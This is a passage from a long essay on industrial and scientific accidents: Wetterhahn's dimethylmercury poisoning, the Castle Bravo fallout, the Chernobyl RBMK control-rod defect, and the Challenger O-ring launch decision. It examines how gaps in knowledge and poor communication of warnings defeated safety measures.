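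OSHA alleged three violations by Dartmouth and classed them as serious, meaning that the college knew or should have known of the hazard. Eddy (1997), in the local newspaper report *Dartmouth Faces Fine Of $13,500*, lists them as too little training on the limits of gloves, an inappropriate glove, and deficiencies in the laboratory's safety plan. Dartmouth replied that it had taken every feasible precaution, given what people knew at the time. OSHA eventually fined it $9,000.

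Both sides had a point. Blayney already gave a standard talk on how chemicals pass through gloves, so the general problem was known. Information on dimethylmercury was much harder to find, and two months after Wetterhahn's death, a technical helpline for laboratory supplies still had none on gloves for the compound. But a chemist who had asked for the test results would have learned that there were none, and could have treated the glove as useless. Chemistry World's *Looking back at how the death of Karen Wetterhahn changed lab safety* reports that some avoided the question by refusing to work with the compound.

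OSHA warned laboratories not to assume that highly qualified researchers have adequate safety information. *The Need for Empirically Derived Permeation Data for Personal Protective Equipment*, a later article on Karen Wetterhahn's death, argues that all advice on protective equipment should be based on tests. Neither OSHA's warning nor the article calls for chemists to learn more about mercury.

### The yield of Castle Bravo

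On 1 March 1954, American scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Bravo, was the first in the Castle series. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons) and remains the largest American nuclear explosion. *Castle Bravo revisited*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), gives the prediction as at most 6 megatons. The usual explanation is that a material the designers had treated as practically inert took part in the reaction. Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel, so the designers had no earlier explosion of this kind to check their model against.

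But the scientists allowed for more than 6 megatons in their safety planning. According to *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), Los Alamos sent the test's scientific leaders a message eleven days beforehand that gave an upper limit of 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told planners to assume an even higher figure when deciding how far away to keep aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

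### Fallout on the islands and the Lucky Dragon

Fallout, the radioactive particles that drop from a nuclear cloud, reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours, and the task force had to evacuate them. About 665 islanders received excessive doses. The Defense Nuclear Agency reports acute radiation effects among some people on the islands and on ships. Wellerstein adds that the Marshallese suffered considerable long-term harm and that the land stayed contaminated for longer than the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had estimated.

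A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 80 miles east of the test site. Fallout reached it after about an hour and a half, according to the Nuclear Museum, and all 23 crew members were exposed to radiation. One died several months later. The official history suggests that his medical treatment may have contributed to his death; Wellerstein takes no position on this.

Many accounts blame Bravo's unexpectedly high yield for the contamination of the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the high yield made the fallout worse but that the islands would have been contaminated anyway, because the height and width of such a cloud depend only weakly on yield. They point to Union, a later test in the series with less than half of Bravo's yield. Its cloud was not very different from Bravo's, rising to 94,000 feet and measuring 45 miles across after ten minutes. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and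 Ristvet at a US defence agency, so their employers had some interest in the answer, but the comparison with Union is persuasive. However, the comparison mainly explains where the fallout landed. A smaller explosion would probably have produced less radioactive material, and the islanders might have received lower doses.

The scientists' more important error was to expect the debris from Bravo to stay in the air much longer than it did. Air in the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, mixes little with the air below, so fine dust can remain there for months, as it did after Krakatoa erupted in 1883.

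An earlier test had misled them. In November 1952 they had detonated Mike, a 10.4-megaton device, at a neighbouring atoll. They knew they could not predict the fallout from so large an explosion, so they withdrew all their staff from the atoll and evacuated the nearest inhabited one. Afterwards they measured puzzlingly little contamination and supposed that the debris had dispersed in the upper atmosphere. Wellerstein writes that Mike had produced a lot of fallout, which blew out to sea. The monitors seem to have measured it only on islands.

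When planners prepared the Castle tests, military budgets had shrunk, and the precautions taken for the Mike test in 1952 looked excessive, partly because they had produced no visible benefit. The planners decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders, though they still required that no test endanger inhabited islands.

### Decisions about weather and exclusion zones

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, announced that the wind had shifted unexpectedly, but the task force's own officers objected. The winds at the important heights had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Before the test, forecasters had plotted the line along which particles from directly above the explosion would land, and it passed no closer than 45 miles to Rongelap. But the cloud spread over tens of miles, so particles could fall far from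 the line.

Other decisions added to the risk. The device was ready on 27 February, and the winds were somewhat better that day and the next, but orders forbade a test before 1 March. The task force also knew that an explosion over land produces more local fallout than one over deep water, and partly for this reason it fired four of the six Castle shots from barges. It put Bravo on the reef because the experiment needed measuring pipes most of a mile long. A reef is a particularly bad site because coral shatters into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly.

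The official Danger Area, about 335 miles by 150, was meant to keep foreign observers and attackers away and offered little protection from fallout. Planners drew its eastern edge west of Ailingnae Atoll so that the people of Rongelap could keep fishing and gathering food there. The Lucky Dragon was outside the Danger Area. For radiation safety, the task force searched a separate wedge, 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long, for ships and aircraft. It turned the wedge to match the forecast winds. The rules did not allow the wedge to include inhabited islands, but the fallout reached them.

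Wellerstein concludes that the radiological disaster was entirely avoidable, even with the uncertainties about yield and weather. This seems right for the people of Rongelap, since early evacuation would have protected them whatever the yield and wind. Protecting the fishermen would have required a much larger exclusion zone.

### What a safety margin can cover

Bravo's yield was a known unknown, meaning the scientists knew they were unsure of it. They could therefore estimate how large it might be and keep aircraft far enough away for the worst case. This safety margin worked even though the actual yield was 2.5 times the prediction.

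An unrecognised gap is a missing fact or wrong belief that nobody has marked as uncertain. Nobody sets a margin for it, so a margin set for another reason covers it only by luck. The 45 miles between Rongelap and the forecast line were enough to allow for a modest error in the wind, but not for a mistake about how soon debris would fall from a very wide cloud. In 1952 planners knew that fallout was uncertain and provided for it. They then misread the results of the Mike test and no longer recognised the gap in their knowledge.

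Wetterhahn's glove shows the same problem on a small scale. The time a liquid takes to diffuse through a sheet grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so if she had worn latex twice as thick, dimethylmercury would have taken about a minute to get through instead of 15 seconds. The extra thickness would have added a generous safety margin against tears but almost none against the chemical.

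Some precautions work even when experts haven't found the gap in their knowledge. Using mercury chloride instead of dimethylmercury would have protected Wetterhahn regardless of what her gloves were made of, just as distance protected the Los Alamos operators when their calculation was wrong. People give up these precautions because they have drawbacks. Wetterhahn would have had to accept measurements she did not trust, and the task force would have had to move whole communities from their homes for an operation that lasted months.

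### Does incomplete understanding count?

Both cases are good evidence for learning more about a hazard. Wetterhahn did not understand how little her gloves protected her, and the Bravo planners did not understand fallout. A glove test would probably have saved Wetterhahn's life, whereas another lesson on plutonium would not have saved Slotin. One could therefore object that these two cases are not evidence against the value of understanding, and the objection is partly right.

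But the objection changes the claim from "understanding guarantees control" to "complete understanding guarantees control", and nobody can rely on the new claim without knowing beforehand that their understanding is complete. Wetterhahn's colleagues believed they knew enough. John Winn, who chaired her department, told Endicott that "None of the chemists here would have felt in peril". A chemist at the University of Vermont told Eddy that he and his colleagues would probably have taken the same precautions. If a critic waits for the accident before deciding who understood the hazard, no accident can count against the claim.

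People could have noticed some warning signs at the time. Sugden was uneasy, the gloves had no test results, and the monitors had apparently taken no measurements of Mike's fallout at sea. But nobody could have known which of these gaps would prove fatal. Sugden pointed out that a chemist may use a thousand different chemicals in a year and would never do any science if she investigated the right protection for each one. She can still ask which of her beliefs have been tested, and take extra care when an untested one is all that protects her from a lethal dose. When the drops fell on Wetterhahn's hand, her only protection was a latex glove about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which nobody had tested against dimethylmercury.

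## Chernobyl in 1986, where those who knew were not those who acted

No colleague could have warned Karen Wetterhahn that her gloves would fail, because nobody had tested them against dimethylmercury. The operators of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine relied on their reactor's emergency shutdown, but tests in late 1983 had shown specialists that it could begin by speeding up the chain reaction. The operators apparently did not know this on 26 April 1986, when one of them pressed the shutdown button and the reactor in Unit 4 exploded within seconds.

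The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), usually called INSAG-1, gives an early count of casualties and evacuees. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died, 203 people had acute radiation sickness, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people from the surrounding 30 km. These figures leave out later cancers.

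### Steam, rods and the reactivity margin

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Graphite slowed the neutrons, and ordinary water boiled as it flowed past the fuel in about 1,660 vertical tubes. In most other power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons even if the water boils away. The water also absorbs some neutrons, as Marsh (2023) notes in *Nuclear Reactor Temperature Runaway*, an accident summary for chemical engineers. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up and the extra heat makes more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this effect a positive void coefficient.

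The effect grew as the fuel aged. A new core contained about 240 extra absorbers, which operators removed as the fuel burned. In April 1986 Unit 4 had one left. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, losing all the water from such a core would increase reactivity by four to five times the margin between critical and prompt critical, far too much for anyone to control. At normal power, an opposite effect from the heating of the fuel kept the reactor stable, but at low power the steam effect could be stronger.

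Operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods. Most hung from above and had a neutron-absorbing section at the top and a graphite section underneath. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite took the absorber's place in the core and kept water out, so moving the rod had a larger effect on the chain reaction. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 m of water remained below the graphite. When the rod started down again, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction there sped up. The absorber arrived only later, because a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

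This hardly mattered if many rods were already partly inserted. The operating reactivity margin was the absorption still provided by the rods in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. The rules required at least 26 at full power and an immediate shutdown at 15. Operators understood the margin as a reserve for evening out the power in a core 7 m high and nearly 12 m across, where distant regions behaved almost like separate reactors.

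The margin also affected how strongly steam raised the power and whether the emergency shutdown would work. Calculations made after the accident showed that with a margin of 30 rods, a shutdown quickly slowed the chain reaction. With 15 rods, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. No alarm warned of a low margin, and a computer about 50 m from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin.

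### The night of 25 to 26 April

The accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, the reactor's cooling pumps would stop until diesel generators took over. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, engineers wanted to shorten this gap by using the energy of a turbine as it ran down. They should have tried this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. A 1982 test on Unit 3 had failed because the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and two more tests followed in 1984 and 1985.

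A commission of the Soviet nuclear safety regulator, chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, reconstructed the events in a 1991 report that INSAG-7 reprints. It found that the plant's managers had treated the test as an electrical one, although it affected the reactor's cooling and protection systems. The rules did not require them to show their plan to the reactor's designers, who might have recognised the danger.

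The crew began to lower the power soon after 1 a.m. on 25 April. By about 7 a.m. the computer gave a margin of 13.2 rods. The rules required a shutdown at that level, but the crew kept the reactor running at half power. They had some reason to distrust the figure, because they had noticed that the computer's program left out 12 rods. At 2 p.m. the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to postpone the test, and they did not start lowering the power again until 11.10 p.m., by which time the margin was back at 26 rods.

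At 12.28 a.m., during a changeover between automatic control systems, the reactor's power dropped from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30, when full power was 3,200. After such a drop, xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up in the reactor. To raise the power again, the operators had to withdraw more control rods. By 1 a.m. they had reached 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, but they decided to go ahead with the test.

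The crew switched on the last two of the eight main pumps, as the plan required. The water entering the core was now only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. At 1.22 a.m. the plant's computer stored the reactor's readings on magnetic tape. After the accident, specialists at another plant used the tape to calculate a margin of 8 rods, a figure the crew never had.

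At 1.23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. It slowed down, and so did the four pumps it was powering. Over the next half-minute the water flow fell by 10 to 15% and slightly more steam formed, but the instruments showed no rise in power. The commission found nothing in this period that required anyone to step in.

At 1.23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Nearly all the rods started down from the top together, and the chain reaction surged in the lower part of the core. Three seconds later alarms showed the power climbing fast. Fuel broke up, and the steam burst some of the tubes. The space around the core could withstand two tubes rupturing at once, and the commission thought damage to three or four fuel assemblies was enough to destroy the reactor. The pressure lifted the heavy cover plate, which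 jammed the rods about halfway down and broke the remaining tubes. The rest of the water turned to steam, which drove the power up further. At 1.24 an engineer logged severe shocks and noted that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

### Earlier warnings

Two Moscow institutes were responsible for the RBMK reactor, and both had received warnings. The Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology was its chief designer, and the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy was its scientific manager.

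The first warning came from the oldest RBMK, at Leningrad, where a fuel channel failed on 30 November 1975 and the plant released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but in 1976 a ministry commission recommended that the institutes check whether the emergency protection could cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute also wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. By 1986 the check had not been done and the system had not been added. The Leningrad crew had also been running with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the ministry's experts had understood that the reactor's design was at fault, but nobody told the people who ran the other RBMKs.

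By 1980 the design institute had listed the main dangers in a study. The institute noted that a smaller rod margin made the steam effect stronger, and that at low power the reaction in one part of the core could become more than ten times as intense as the average. It used the study for the safety analysis of the next two units planned at Chernobyl.

The clearest warning came in November and December 1983, when physicists measured the effect of the rods during the start-up of the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They found the same effect when Chernobyl's Unit 4 started up. The Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. The commission thought these steps might have prevented the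 accident.

In February 1984 the chief designer told the other organisations and all RBMK plants that it planned to allow at most 150 control rods to be fully withdrawn, with the others inserted at least half a metre. It never imposed the limit, and the operating procedures stayed the same. INSAG reports a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and supposes that people then forgot the matter.

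The warning about the rods reached the plants, at least as a letter, but the real causes of the Leningrad accident did not. Neither was included in the operators' instructions. Those instructions gave the 15-rod limit on the reactivity margin without explaining that it affected the shutdown, so an operator could reasonably expect the emergency button to stop the reactor. They also left the margin out of the list of important operating parameters, and the chapter on planned shutdowns did not cover maintaining it.

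The designers did not fully understand the danger either. They had no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power, although the test took place at about 6%. Their safety analysis had predicted that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its water, but its power would have surged. Soviet computers were outdated, and adequate three-dimensional models of the core appeared only shortly before the accident. Even the proposed limit of 150 rods would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. The commission concluded that the designers knew of the defects but had never calculated how bad the consequences could be.

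The third of the six conditions for control failed most clearly, because the people who decided to continue the test lacked knowledge that others had. The operators also did not know the limits of their main barrier and could not see the margin in time. These weaknesses had existed for years before the test exposed them. Safety scientists call such weaknesses latent conditions.

### What INSAG withdrew in 1992

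In August 1986 Soviet scientists told experts in Vienna that an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff had caused the accident. INSAG, which did not know about the defect in the rods, found this plausible. It wrote its report, INSAG-1, within about a week and warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

Some Soviet specialists had already pointed to that defect. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the core's design had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. By the end of the month, experts from the power ministry had also identified the control rods as a cause. But Aleksandrov, whose institute was responsible for the reactor, chaired the two official meetings in June that cleared its design and blamed only staff errors. Western analysts then found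 it hard to reproduce the power surge from steam alone, and some suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

INSAG-7 went back over the charges against the operators in the light of this new information.

| Charge in 1986 | Did INSAG keep it in 1992? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No | No such rule existed before the accident |
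| They let the power fall to 30 megawatts by mistake | No | Recent reports suggested no operator error as such; Shteynberg's commission could not settle the point |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown for when both turbines stop | No | Procedures required this at low power, and a shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | Mostly no | They failed to reset one trip level, against the rules, but another remained active |
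| They disconnected the emergency cooling | In part | The chief engineer had approved it, but the reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours without it |
| They ran all eight main pumps | In part | No rule forbade this, but the flow through some pumps exceeded a limit |
| They ran the reactor with too few rods in the core | Yes | The margin was below 15 rods |
| They departed from the test plan | Yes | They changed the conditions on the spot and began at 200 megawatts |

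INSAG thought that neither the disconnected cooling nor the protection of the steam drums had affected the accident. The violation of the rod margin did affect it, though for reasons INSAG had not fully appreciated in 1986. INSAG criticized the changed test most harshly, saying that when the operators could not restore the planned power, they should have stopped and had someone evaluate the new conditions. It also held that the rods were so far out that they would have compromised the shutdown even without the design fault.

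Shteynberg's commission was more lenient about the low power, since no document had prohibited it. It also described how a crew could have reached the same state without breaking the rules. If an RBMK at full power with a margin of 26 rods had automatically cut its output after a fault, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 within about an hour. Shutting down at that point might have caused the same accident. If this is right, the accident did not require an improbable series of violations. A separate study by psychologists had found Chernobyl's staff no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants.

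It is harder to say whether the operators would have behaved differently if they had known about the rods, but the commission thought that such knowledge might well have deterred them. One could argue that more information would not have changed much, since they knew the 15-rod limit and still ran the reactor below it for about six hours on 25 April. But they misunderstood what the limit was for. An operator who thinks a low margin makes the power harder to balance may accept it to finish a test that is already nine hours late. If he knew that a low margin could make the shutdown button set off an accident, he would have a strong reason to abandon the test after the power fell to 30 megawatts.

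### Dyatlov, the designers and later accounts

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, oversaw the test. A Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he served three. He thought even INSAG-7 was unfair to the operators. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov (1995) objected in particular to the claim that the high flow of water had caused boiling right at the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable. He had already written to the head of the IAEA about this in 1987.

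Dyatlov had an obvious interest in the answer, but Shteynberg's commission gave him some support on this point. It found steam only in the upper part of the core before the test, and thought that running eight pumps had if anything hindered the surge. INSAG's own text, published in the same volume as the commission's report, says that boiling began at or near the bottom of the core. Dyatlov's defence of the decision to continue was weaker, because the test plan specified 700 megawatts and nobody had analysed what would happen at 200.

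The designers' side accepted that the reactor had faults but gave more weight to the operators' breaches of the rules. In March 1990, senior figures at the two institutes and the director of a third wrote that the accident had resulted from "bringing the reactor to a state which did not conform to the operating regulations". In a 1991 report, a group of Soviet experts that included the heads of both institutes listed the reactor's drawbacks but maintained that it had been safe in all authorised conditions.

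The design institute also calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and concluded that something else, such as a pump failure, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission replied that small changes in the assumed state of the core greatly altered such results, and that nobody had published proof of another trigger in four years. Pump records showed that the pumps had kept working until the reactor was breaking up. INSAG considered the rods a probable decisive factor but declined to name a definite cause. It argued that, for judging the design, it was enough that the defect existed, that it could have caused the accident, and that people had known about it and left it in place.

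Some later accounts have not adopted INSAG's revised view. A fact sheet from the European Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear professionals, states that the accident happened when the crew switched off safety systems for a test. This largely repeats the 1986 version, although the fact sheet also describes the reactor as prone to power surges. A commentary in Nuclear Engineering International gives one reason that version spread so easily. Western nuclear spokesmen needed to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, so they stressed the differences in design but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

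The evidence best supports the view that the operators took a serious risk when they improvised a test in a reactor they were struggling to control, but could not have known how large that risk was. The people in the best position to tell them had failed to do so.

### Changes to the other RBMKs

Within six weeks of the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced measures for the remaining RBMKs, including solutions to problems that specialists had described years earlier. The Kurchatov Institute later admitted that years of accident-free work with military reactors had led its people to believe that correct instructions were enough for safety.

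Most of the important changes worked whether or not an operator understood them. INSAG, relying on what Soviet officials told the group, lists these:

- Plants put up to 90 extra absorbers in each core and changed to more highly enriched fuel, so that steam raised the power less.
- New rods left no column of water at the bottom of the core, and all rods could go in fully within 12 seconds instead of 18.
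- A separate system of 24 fast rods could make a large cut in the chain reaction in less than 2.5 seconds.

As an early measure, technicians also moved the upper stops so that most rods always remained 1.2 m inside the core. This had much the same effect as the limit proposed in 1984, but nobody had to remember it.

Other changes still relied on the operators. They now had to keep the reactor above 700 megawatts in steady operation and shut it down if the margin fell to 30 rods, twice the old limit. A control room display showed them the margin, which the computer recalculated every five minutes. Disabling the emergency protection now took two keys, and the rules forbade it while the reactor was producing power. Updated instructions covered what engineers had learned from the accident.

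After engineers redesigned the rods, the chief designer could state that an RBMK needed a margin of 26 to 30 rods to balance its power. The operators in 1986 had believed that the margin served this purpose, and the engineers' changes to the reactor made that belief much closer to the truth.

The people planning fuel use had to know that the new fuel weakened the steam effect only if plants replaced it on the old schedule. INSAG warned that the danger from steam would increase again if plants used the extra enrichment to keep fuel in the reactor longer.

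## Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, where engineers' warnings did not stop the flight

Chernobyl's operators pressed a shutdown button without knowing that it could speed up the reaction. But before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers warned their own managers and some of NASA's about the part that failed.

On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's two booster rockets and burned into the main fuel tank. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching because of the cold. Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after engineers had again raised a concern.

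### A joint with two rubber rings

Each booster contained solid fuel in four steel segments, which workers stacked at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. At each joint between segments, known as a "field joint", the rim of one segment fitted like a tongue into a fork-shaped rim on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, lay in grooves around the joint to close the gap between tongue and fork. A layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a backup.

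In 1977, engineers pressurised a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened by up to 1.3 mm, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. The rings sealing the joint would therefore have to spring outwards to stay in contact with the metal as the gap grew.

Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, did. Leon Ray of Marshall called the unchanged design unacceptable, and in 1978 he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". He drafted another in 1979, and a copy went to George Hardy, who then ran the booster project. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, often called the Rogers Commission, found no reply to either memo.

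In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, but a senior official waived the requirement in March 1983. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would work in nearly all cases, despite warnings in their own documents that it might not.

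The two rings were also vulnerable to common-cause failure. They were made of the same rubber and sat in the same joint, so a widening gap or a cold night affected both.

### How damage became normal

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten into a primary ring. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called what followed the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes this as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation.

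Vaughan traced a cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review compared any new damage with the damage accepted last time, instead of with the original expectation of no damage. The standard could therefore fall a long way even though no single decision lowered it by much.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
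|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion of a primary ring, 1.3 mm deep | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Managers accepted that erosion might recur, up to a calculated 2.3 mm |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas passed the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
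| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | The primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and the secondary ring eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Hot gas passed the primary ring in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |

Each acceptance rested on a technical argument. After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 2.3 mm from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal after losing 2.4 mm, a margin of about 5%. Then a ring in the joint between the motor and its exhaust nozzle on 51-B lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

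Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, said the calculation was wrong because it assumed that the ring sealed, and this one never had. Before the flight, technicians had tested the joint by pumping in air at 100 pounds per square inch, but the putty could have held that pressure and hidden a faulty ring, so Marshall raised the test pressure to 200 for later nozzle joints. Mulloy's explanation was plausible, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that such a large error should also have made him doubt the calculation for the field joints.

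The stronger leak check also caused damage, because the air blew holes in the putty that directed jets of hot gas at the O-rings. As the test pressure went from 50 to 100 to 200 psi, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA both knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol specialist on the seals, wrote to his vice president that a failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the company's slow-moving seal task force with the word "HELP!"

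But the engineers also helped to make the damage seem acceptable. Boisjoly later testified that he had been comfortable flying in conditions that earlier flights had already encountered. In December 1985 Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's motor project, asked Marshall to drop the O-ring problem from its tracking system, although the task force had not yet found a solution. Brian Russell, who had written to McDonald to request this, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy refused the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. It therefore did not appear as an open constraint in the review for Challenger's last flight.

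### The teleconference of 27 January

By late afternoon on 27 January, forecasters expected an overnight low of 22°F and about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. Ebeling called a meeting of engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah. McDonald, who was at Kennedy, asked for a teleconference with Marshall and told Ebeling that the engineers, not the programme managers, should decide on a safe launch temperature. Testimony in the Presidential Commission's report describes the conversations that followed in detail.

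At 8.45 p.m. Eastern time, the engineers began presenting about 14 charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary ring, because the rubber would be harder, the grease thicker and the squeeze on the ring weaker. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Even a short delay could be dangerous, because the secondary ring was reliable for only the first 170 milliseconds after ignition and had little chance of sealing after 330 milliseconds.

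His main evidence was flight 51-C, the coldest so far, with a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C). He had seen jet-black grease between the rings, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the two damaged joints. Tests in 1985 also supported him. Engineers compressed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

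Someone on the line objected that gas had also passed the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that 51-C had much more soot. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who managed the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

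Hardy, by then a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not launch over its objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and he complained that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He later accepted that he might have asked whether he should wait until April to launch, but doubted that the engineers in Utah had heard him.

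Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, went up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each gave up when he saw he was not getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

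Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

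McDonald went on arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. Around 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy considered that matter settled at his level. Neither Aldrich nor his superior, Jesse Moore, learned of Thiokol's objection before the launch. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about it.

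On the morning of the launch, an ice crew measured about 8°F near the lower end of the right booster. They did not report it because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. The joint that failed was between the two lowest segments of that booster. The joints were at an estimated 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

### The burden of proof

The third of the six conditions for control failed because those with final authority lacked knowledge that others had. This does not explain Lund's decision, since he had presented the warning himself. He testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. Boisjoly felt this reversal during the call, but Lund did not notice it until several days later.

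Reversing the burden of proof was decisive because the evidence was inconclusive. Three test motors had fired at between 40 and 49°F without damage to their O-rings, and in two tests at 30°F a ring had sealed in time. But technicians had smoothed out holes in the putty before firing at least some test motors, and the 30°F tests did not use a real joint. Nobody had flown a shuttle anywhere near 31°F. An expert could honestly say only that the joint might fail, which was enough to stop the launch if the contractor had to prove the joint safe, but not if the contractor had to prove it unsafe.

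Mulloy had a point about the proposed limit, because 53°F was the coldest temperature flown so far, not a measured threshold. Even McDonald understood why NASA questioned it, but he did not understand why NASA would accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature for which anyone had claimed to qualify the motor. Boisjoly and his colleagues knew enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, although they could not prove that the joint would fail.

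### The flights without damage

The managers also overlooked some of the evidence about temperature by comparing only the flights with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and these temperatures show no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission, which counted erosion, escaping gas and excessive heating as damage, later plotted all the flights, including those without damage, and found a clear pattern.

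| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

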